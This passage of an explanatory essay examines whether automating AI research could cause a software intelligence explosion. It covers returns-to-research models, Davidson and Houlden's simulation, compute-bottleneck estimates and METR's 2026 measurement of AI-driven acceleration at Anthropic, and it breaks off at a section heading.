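Both arguments assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which is slightly wrong for chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of density makes the next improvement take about 15 percent more research. If computing speed behaves the same way, Yudkowsky's second doubling takes 1.15 years instead of 1, and the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of 4.

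The argument fails completely at the difficulty estimated for the whole economy. Each doubling takes about ten times as much work as the last, but the researchers are only twice as fast, so the second doubling takes over ten years and the third more than fifty.

The argument also assumes that research is only thinking. A new generation of chips needs new factories, which take years to build however fast the chip designers think. Improved software avoids this delay because a company can run it on the machines it already has.

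In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky called the passage an illustration of positive feedback and wrote that endless doubling at a fixed rate "is not justified". In the later *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from years in the future and doubts that chips would then improve ten times as fast. Better tools help human engineers only to a limited extent, and the feedback loop becomes strong only when the computers do the thinking.

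### Putting the loop into the equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the modern version of the loop, in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better at AI research, and the larger workforce builds still better AI systems. Forecasters call this the *software feedback loop* when software improves but computing power stays fixed.

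The idea production function can show whether such a loop speeds up or slows down. Let A be the quality of AI software. It doubles when a company can run twice as many equally able AI researchers on the same computers, or finds some other improvement that is just as useful for research. If AI systems do all the research, then research effort S is simply a constant c times A. Putting that into the equation gives:

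growth of A = α × (c × A)^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each time A doubles, the extra researchers raise the pace by a factor of 2^λ, and the harder problems lower it by a factor of 2^β. The pace therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), and the time needed for a doubling changes by the inverse, 2^(β − λ). Since the returns to research, r, are λ divided by β, we can replace β with λ/r:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

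If r is below 1, the exponent is positive, so each doubling takes longer than the one before, though software keeps improving. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty, and software grows exponentially. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The threshold is at 1 because r is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. When r is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as good, which gives four times as many researchers. When r is 0.5, it makes software only 1.4 times as good, so the number of researchers grows more slowly than total research.

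Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same threshold, r above 1, for fixed computing power. That threshold applies only if thinking can replace computing power in research. Otherwise, r above 1 is not enough, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

The next table takes λ as 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

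| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The tenth alone takes | All further doublings finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 53 months | 14 months | no limit |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months | 1 month | no limit |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 months | 11 days | 9.2 months of the start |
| 2 | 29% less | 3.3 months | 32 hours | 3.4 months of the start |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold in every row. A moderate increase in r, from 0.7 to 1.2, cuts the time they take from more than four years to about six months.

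λ affects how quickly the pace changes, but not whether it rises or falls. If λ is 0.3 and r is 1.2, each doubling is only 3 percent shorter than the last, and ten doublings take 8.6 months instead of 6.3.

The last column is Yudkowsky's infinity again. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that probably nobody in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he explains that the equation could still describe a long stretch of progress well before some limit takes over, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve. Ord also notes that A measures efficiency here, so strictly speaking, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of research labour. A company could also use its researchers to make AI more intelligent.

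### How much progress could fit into a year?

To turn the loop into years of progress, we also need to know how fast it starts and where it stops. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates both. Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the amount of thinking devoted to AI research by 900, while the company's computing power stays the same.

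**The initial speed-up.** Thirty times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would do 900 times as much thinking, but Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would speed up only about 15-fold. They assume that half the input to software research is thinking and the other half is computing power for experiments, so they take the square root of any gain in thinking. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up progress 5.5-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work.

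Five AI researchers' survey answers about the same scenario imply a speed-up by a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Another estimate, 21, is based on researchers' guesses about how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

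Their median estimate of r, the returns to research, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They base this mainly on how much past research has improved AI software. Their median for λ is 0.3, the product of 0.6 for duplicated work and 0.5 for the share of thinking in research.

These medians allow a rough calculation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. If r stayed at 1, software would double 32 times in the first year, which is eight years of progress at the recent rate. Since they attribute half of AI progress to software, that equals four years of AI progress overall. If r stayed at 0.7, progress would slow from the start, but the first year would still bring about two years of AI progress. If r stayed at 1.2, software would become infinitely good after 11 months.

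The last result is impossible, so the model has to include a limit on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden put that limit at 6 to 16 tenfold improvements over the starting software. This is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at their reference rate of one tenfold improvement a year.

They estimate this range by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's learning over a lifetime takes roughly 10^24 calculations, and they guess that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28. Software could therefore improve tenfold about four times, or between two and six times given the uncertainty, before AI learned as efficiently as people do.

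They then estimate how much more efficient learning could become than it is in the brain. The brain has about 10^14 connections but, at one piece of information per second, takes in only about a billion pieces in thirty years. By the rules AI developers use to balance a model's size against its training data, that is far too little data. They estimate that correcting the imbalance could make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals, a factor of 3 to 100. Together with several smaller gains, these multiply to between 4 and 14 tenfold increases. They lower the upper estimate to 10 tenfold increases because some of the gains may overlap.

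Progress slows before software reaches its ceiling. In the model, r falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 tenfold improvements away. Progress starts to slow when r falls to 1, which happens a sixth of the way there, after slightly less than two tenfold improvements.

Davidson and Houlden combine these ranges in a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the path that software would follow, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a given result is the estimated probability of that result. For three of the inputs, including the initial speed-up, each doubling within the range is equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 comes up as often as one between 16 and 32. The distance to the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

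| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these figures to about 60, 40, 20 and 10 percent, and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. For comparison, GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT were three years apart. Fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require either far more room for improvement than they think likely or a fundamentally new kind of AI.

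The three-year result is fairly easy to reproduce by hand. If r stays at 1, getting three years of AI progress in one year requires six years of software progress, which means an initial speed-up of at least 6. Under the paper's range for the initial speed-up, the chance of that is 60 percent. The chance that r starts above 1 is 58 percent. A high r can make up for a low initial speed-up, and vice versa, so the overall probability is close to both figures.

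In a second version, AI takes over research gradually during the five years before full automation. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year is 59 percent, and the chance of fitting in ten rises to 32 percent. Most of the increase probably comes from the inputs, because this version starts earlier, when r is higher and the ceiling is further away.

### Guesses about the ceiling

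Several readers who discussed the paper with Davidson online thought its inputs were too uncertain for such a formal model. One pointed to the estimate that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning method could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient. The paper gives no reason why the factor couldn't be 300, or 3 million. The same reader worried that the simulation would lead people to assume there was much more evidence behind it than there was.

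Davidson agreed that this estimate was especially poorly grounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of various improvements, and he accepted that a wider range would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely. But he defended the simulation itself, which takes only a few lines of code. It shows what a set of guesses implies, and anyone who disagrees with them can enter their own.

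This defence is much stronger for three years of progress than for ten. Another reader examined which of the model's inputs mattered. Without a ceiling, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18 percent to about 60 percent, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. If the ceiling stays but r doesn't fall until software reaches it, the chance is 33 percent. The decline in r lowers the chance of three years of progress in one year by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

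When Davidson raised the top of the range by six orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent. The three-year result hardly changed. The 20 percent figure therefore depends mostly on guesses about how good software can get and how r falls along the way.

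The error could go in either direction. Davidson noted that r might fall below 1 after a few tenfold steps even if the ceiling were very far away, which would make his model too optimistic about speed. The paper also argues that ten tenfold steps would be far more than anyone has measured in AI, since the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency is about a hundredfold. A reader replied that this figure measures how much less computing power it takes to match an old model, whereas the ceiling concerns how much better a new model can get with the same computing power. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument. The reader added that the cost of transistors fell about a hundred-million-fold between 1969 and 2005.

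Training data may be a more serious problem. AI companies made much of their recent progress by training on text that people had already written, and a larger research workforce can't find another body of text as large as the internet. Davidson called this one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He thought AI researchers might make up for the shortage by creating tasks that teach skills models lack and ordinary web pages teach poorly.

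The forecast is too low in one respect, because companies would probably keep adding computing power. Davidson estimated that tripling it would make AI progress two to three times as fast, though progress would still slow once r fell below 1.

### Waiting for new models to train

In the equation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a company that invents a better training method gets the full benefit only after training a new model, which can take months. If software initially doubles every 11 days, a 100-day training run takes as long as about nine doublings at that rate.

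Davidson examined this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought. He concluded that retraining would delay the acceleration but not prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given level of ability, the company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time.

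Shortening training runs to keep up with faster progress has a fairly small effect on how quickly progress accelerates. When r is 2.5 and λ is 0.3, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training runs must then take half as long, which uses up one more doubling, so the pace doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five. When Davidson and Houlden include this adjustment in their simulation, the chance of three years of progress in one year stays at 57 percent.

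The delays in the research note are much longer. Davidson's calculations start with a training run of fixed length. If that run takes 100 days, the acceleration takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other inputs are extreme. If the run takes 30 days, the acceleration takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than seven months.

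The two results differ because the simulation treats training time as already included in the initial speed-up. An initial speed-up of 8 is therefore too high for anyone who expects the first runs to take 100 days. The four-month results look especially doubtful, since a single 100-day run would leave only about three weeks for everything else. Most of the progress would have to come from improvements that don't need a new model, such as training an existing model further or giving it better tools.

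Ord studies the same delay more generally. He calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the *generation time*, and shows that ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Otherwise there are only finitely many generations before any date, and each adds a finite amount. He thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten the loop without limit. Redesigning the tools around a model might take seconds and redesigning its training might take months, but developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. If nothing else changed, the fastest loops would probably run out of improvements quickly.

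A minimum generation time can remove most of the advantage of a high r. Suppose each generation doubles software quality and takes at least a month. With r at 2, ten doublings then take ten months instead of 3.3, the same as with r at 1. A company could still go faster by making larger improvements in each generation, but it would have to find those improvements without help from the intermediate models.

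If each generation improves AI by a similar factor, Ord expects growth to speed up while AI systems take over the research and shorten the loop, and then to settle into a much faster exponential. Growth would eventually flatten as AI approached its limits, but the middle stage could still bring a lot of progress in a short time.

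## What do measurements say about the returns to AI research?

The software feedback loop speeds up on its own only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Nobody can observe r directly, but when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, it equals the ratio of their growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so a threefold rise in a year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

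### How fast research effort has grown

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) counts the people who published papers on a subject, though no single count covers everything that goes into AI research. Its results imply that the number of authors grew by about 90 percent a year in computer vision with deep learning from 2012 to 2022, and by about 60 percent a year in reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2019. Older parts of computer science grew by only 7 to 9 percent a year.

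Staff at the leading AI companies has grown even faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites growth of 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold across AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. At these rates, staff doubles in less than ten months, while the research effort behind computer chips took about ten years to double. These counts include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

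Computing power is the other large input. The total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and experiments use much of what AI companies spend on research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, broadly defined, and 10 percent to the final training runs of released models. No company publishes yearly figures for experiments alone, so the paper uses the growth in chips' total computing power instead.

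AI systems have recently become an input to AI research too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out of their estimate because it was probably still a small share of total spending, and because their figure for software progress comes from earlier years.

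### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually measure software progress by tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI did this for 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The computing power needed for training halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the yearly gain could be from 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. For image recognition, the halving time is about nine months, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months.

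Those estimates cover only the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues list two attempts to include everything that improves a model, such as better prompting and further training. One gives 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold.

The cost of running a model matters as much to the feedback loop as the cost of training it, because the running cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Tadepalli uses a study of what companies charge for open models that reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study finds that running costs fall 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The study covers only a small number of models over less than two years.

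All these figures are based on the assumption that an algorithm saves the same share of computing power in a small training run as in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. Dividing the total by that factor leaves a gain of only 2.6-fold that is the same at every scale, or about 9 percent a year.

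Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which ability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. If computing power is 100 and algorithm quality is 10, ability is 1,000. Raising algorithm quality to 100 increases ability to 10,000, but further improvements have no effect without more computing power, so a feedback loop running on fixed hardware would stop there.

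They also give a more hopeful explanation. Companies expected to keep buying more computing power, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at large scale. Researchers with fixed hardware would have a reason to look for different ones, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. The historical figures can't show how many such algorithms exist.

### Estimates of r by field

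Erdil and colleagues estimate r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have tested thousands of proposed changes. The researchers convert Stockfish's ratings into efficiency gains and measure effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers run each day.

Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while the number of tests grew 23 percent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fit the full idea production function to the data, allowing for random jumps in progress, they get an r of 0.83. The fitted λ is only 0.39, so the pace of progress responds weakly to extra tests. Simple division gives a higher r because it treats all of the improvement as a result of the increase in tests, when much of it would have happened with a constant number.

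The other four fields each have only one figure for progress over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues therefore start with very broad assumptions, under which r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and use each field's figure to narrow the range.

| Software | Period | Estimate of r | 90% range | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
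| Linear programming, used for planning and scheduling | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The best-measured field has the lowest estimate. Tadepalli also lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimate for language models, which is 1.89 with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

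Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, take the computer vision result as the most relevant of the five and adjust it upwards. They think r could be up to 2 times higher because gains from better training methods multiply with gains from later improvements, such as giving a model tools. It could be up to 2 times higher again because efficiency measurements don't fully capture new abilities. With these adjustments, their best guess for r is 1 to 4. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

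Both adjustments are judgements, and they matter a great deal once computing power stops growing. Eth and Davidson halve their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs on fixed hardware. If they had halved the computer vision estimate of 1.4 without first raising it, they would have got 0.7, a value at which the loop slows down.

### How much the result depends on the data

Changing only the measure of progress can move r from far below the threshold to far above it. Tadepalli sets the growth of research effort at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. The next table divides various measures of progress by 0.86.

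| Measure of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, all gains | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running language models | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Everything that improves a model, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Tadepalli pools the first four measures into a figure of 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. The 95 percent interval, including the uncertainty in both growth rates, is 0.45 to 2.52. The two rates also come from different years. The staff growth rate covers the boom since late 2022, while the data on language model training end in 2023 and begin when laboratories were much smaller.

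Measures of effort are no better. A field's boundaries are partly arbitrary, and Erdil and colleagues note that defining a young field narrowly makes its measured effort grow faster, because it starts from so few people. That lowers the estimate of r for the same progress. Counting authors also gives a student writing a first paper the same weight as a researcher on a leading laboratory's main project. Companies could improve some of these measures by tracking headcount and how they divide computing power, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists among the figures they could collect fairly easily.

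Longer data series add less information than their length suggests. Erdil and colleagues refitted the 67 years of American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues had used. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They can't even rule out that λ is zero, which would mean research effort had no effect on productivity. The evidence that effort matters is much stronger for Stockfish, but developers could still have run more tests because they saw promising ideas, rather than found more ideas because they ran more tests.

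In AI, the most serious problem is that staff and computing power grew together. Suppose efficiency triples each year while staff grows 2.4-fold and computing power 3.3-fold. Dividing the exponential growth rate of efficiency by that of staff alone gives an r of 1.25. If the two inputs are equally important, effort has grown at the average of their rates, and r is 1.06.

A loop on fixed hardware is weaker than either figure suggests, because only the number of AI researchers grows. If researchers and computing power are equally important, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by only 1.41, and the loop behaves as if r were half as large, or 0.53. The same history is therefore compatible with progress that either speeds up or slows down, depending on how much of the past progress came from extra computing power.

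### Can thinking replace computing power?

The main objection to a software feedback loop is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and thinking. If every experiment in a laboratory needs one researcher and one machine for a week, hiring more researchers without buying machines adds no experiments, so the elasticity is zero. The elasticity would be higher if the extra researchers could find ways to answer the same questions with smaller experiments.

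The next table shows how much research effort rises when thinking increases and computing power stays fixed, assuming both are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | about 300 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derives how the feedback loop depends on this elasticity. When the elasticity is above 1, the loop can keep speeding up if r is above 1. When the elasticity is 1, r multiplied by the share of thinking in research must be above 1, so with a share of one half, r must be above 2. When the elasticity is below 1, computing power eventually caps research effort, and progress can keep speeding up only if software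 gets easier to improve as it advances. If software did get easier to improve, a fixed number of human researchers would also produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

An elasticity just below 1 could still allow a great deal of progress before the cap mattered. In the example above, research effort could rise about 300-fold with an elasticity of 0.89, but only double with an elasticity of 0.5.

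### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution from how much computing power AI companies bought per employee. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have bought much more computing power per employee. The elasticity is 1 if companies use 10 percent more computing per employee when pay rises 10 percent relative to the price of computing.

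The data consist of 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Headcounts come from a business database, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu fit two versions of the model. One measures the computing input as the total computing power available for research and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing power.

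The other version measures it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra thinking alone would add nothing.

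The results conflict because a unit of computing power became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. In the version based on total computing power, companies seem to have bought more computing power because its price fell. In the version based on frontier-sized experiments, they seem to have kept paying for these experiments despite the rising price, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

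Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies may have bought more computing power mainly because larger models turned out to work better, which would make the elasticity estimate of 2.58 too high. That estimate also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though its margin of error includes 1.

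The estimate based on frontier-sized experiments has a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes in their data, so the data can hardly show what happens when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

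### Davidson's replies

Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why fixed computing power might not stop the loop. The simplest is that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

This works well if the useful experiments stay the same size, but it doesn't work if researchers must test ideas close to the scale of their best model. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the power of experiments and of the main training run by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments researchers can run doesn't change.

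Companies might avoid frontier-sized experiments by extrapolating from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If every experiment could be a thousand times smaller, a company could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-time gain, and AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep the loop going. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that small experiments would miss many improvements because the benefits appear only at large scale.

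Abundant thinking could also make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and compare its results with those of every earlier experiment. They could also focus on work that needs little computing power, such as writing better prompts or connecting models to tools. Eth and Davidson suggest, much more speculatively, that AI researchers might replace machine learning with systems they design directly, without training.

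Human researchers already do most of these things when computing power is short, so these replies make an elasticity near zero hard to believe, but they don't show that it is above 1. Eth and Davidson themselves expect the workarounds to slow progress. They add that researchers have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that fixed hardware would leave no new scales to explore.

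Eth and Davidson halved r, which matches Whitfill and Wu's formula if the elasticity is 1 and thinking makes up half of research. Thinking's share may be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If thinking makes up a third of research, Eth and Davidson's original range for r of 1 to 4 would fall to between 0.3 and 1.3.

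### Efficiency and ability

Most estimates of r treat many copies of a weak AI researcher as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli doubts this, since no number of first-year computer science students could replace a brilliant researcher. His model separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI systems can do on the tasks they have mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks they can do. Both must improve fast enough. If capability lags, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if efficiency lags, computing power has to cover too many tasks.

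The efficiency condition is that r must be above 1. Tadepalli derives an equivalent number for capability from how quickly AI systems take over the remaining human tasks. METR's time horizon has been doubling every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do.

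This gives returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both returns are above 1 in 49 percent of runs. The return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of runs, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop speeds up.

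The capability figure depends on METR's 96 tasks having the same mix of lengths as the tasks in AI research, which is a strong assumption because METR chose them for testing models. Tadepalli also leaves experiments out of his model, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop a loop that meets both conditions. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an accelerating loop.

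### The logarithm of computing power

A different problem, raised by Toby Ord, is that AI performance increases only with the logarithm of computing power. The Epoch Capabilities Index follows this pattern closely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training computing adds about 15 points, so adding 30 points takes a hundredfold increase.

This doesn't lower r, because r counts doublings of efficiency rather than benchmark points. If a company uses a doubling of efficiency to run twice as many AI researchers, the logarithm doesn't matter. If it trains a more capable model instead, the doubling adds only about 4.5 points, and the strength of the loop depends on how much more research those points make possible.

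If every point raises research effort by the same percentage, effort can still grow exponentially as the score rises steadily. With r at 1, which is Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate, progress speeds up if each point adds more than about 15 percent to research effort. At 15 percent per point, effort roughly doubles every 4.5 points. But if every point adds the same absolute amount of effort, effort rises only with the logarithm of efficiency. Progress then slows however capable the models become, as long as improvements keep getting harder to find.

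Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. Even if that estimate were accurate, each point would raise productivity by only about 9 percent.

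That is below the 15 percent threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9 percent is an average over a period when AI systems were becoming much more useful for research, so the most recent points may have added more than the early ones. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 2 instead of 1, each point would need to add only about 8 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough to speed up progress.

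## Is AI research already moving faster?

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed measurement so far. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR's main result is that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

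Some of the evidence comes from models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The company had put the speed-up at 1.7 in its technical document for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

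The result depends a lot on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, which means the year brought anywhere from barely more than one year of progress to almost three.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. The scores may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

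Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, a judgement based partly on evidence it could not publish. METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI would be multiplying that pace by about 1.6.

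Part of the case is that other explanations for the acceleration are weak. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures, found that training compute had not grown faster than before, and is confident that faster growth did not cause the faster pace. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it also did so before October 2025. If training compute grew fourfold a year both before and after that date, it would add equally to the pace in both periods, so it could not explain the increase.

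More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also raise the pace. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. The effect of a one-off increase in research effort usually fades as problems get harder. For the same reason, METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, since it would require some other input to grow remarkably fast, but AI labour has grown that fast.

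Anthropic measures this growth with an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI systems. At the second-highest of the index's six levels, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at that level rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

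The timing also suggests AI was not the only cause. Benchmark scores began to climb faster in October 2025, but AI was still leading less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so its 80 percent figure applies to the acceleration as of October 2026, not to the whole year. Staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

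The 80 percent figure is the hardest part of the assessment to check. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can compare the benchmark trend with the scores of public models, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even with access to all of it.

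Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that Chan and Huamani quote. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a reasonable concern, though McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such information private.

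METR took no payment for the study, although Anthropic provided free access to its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

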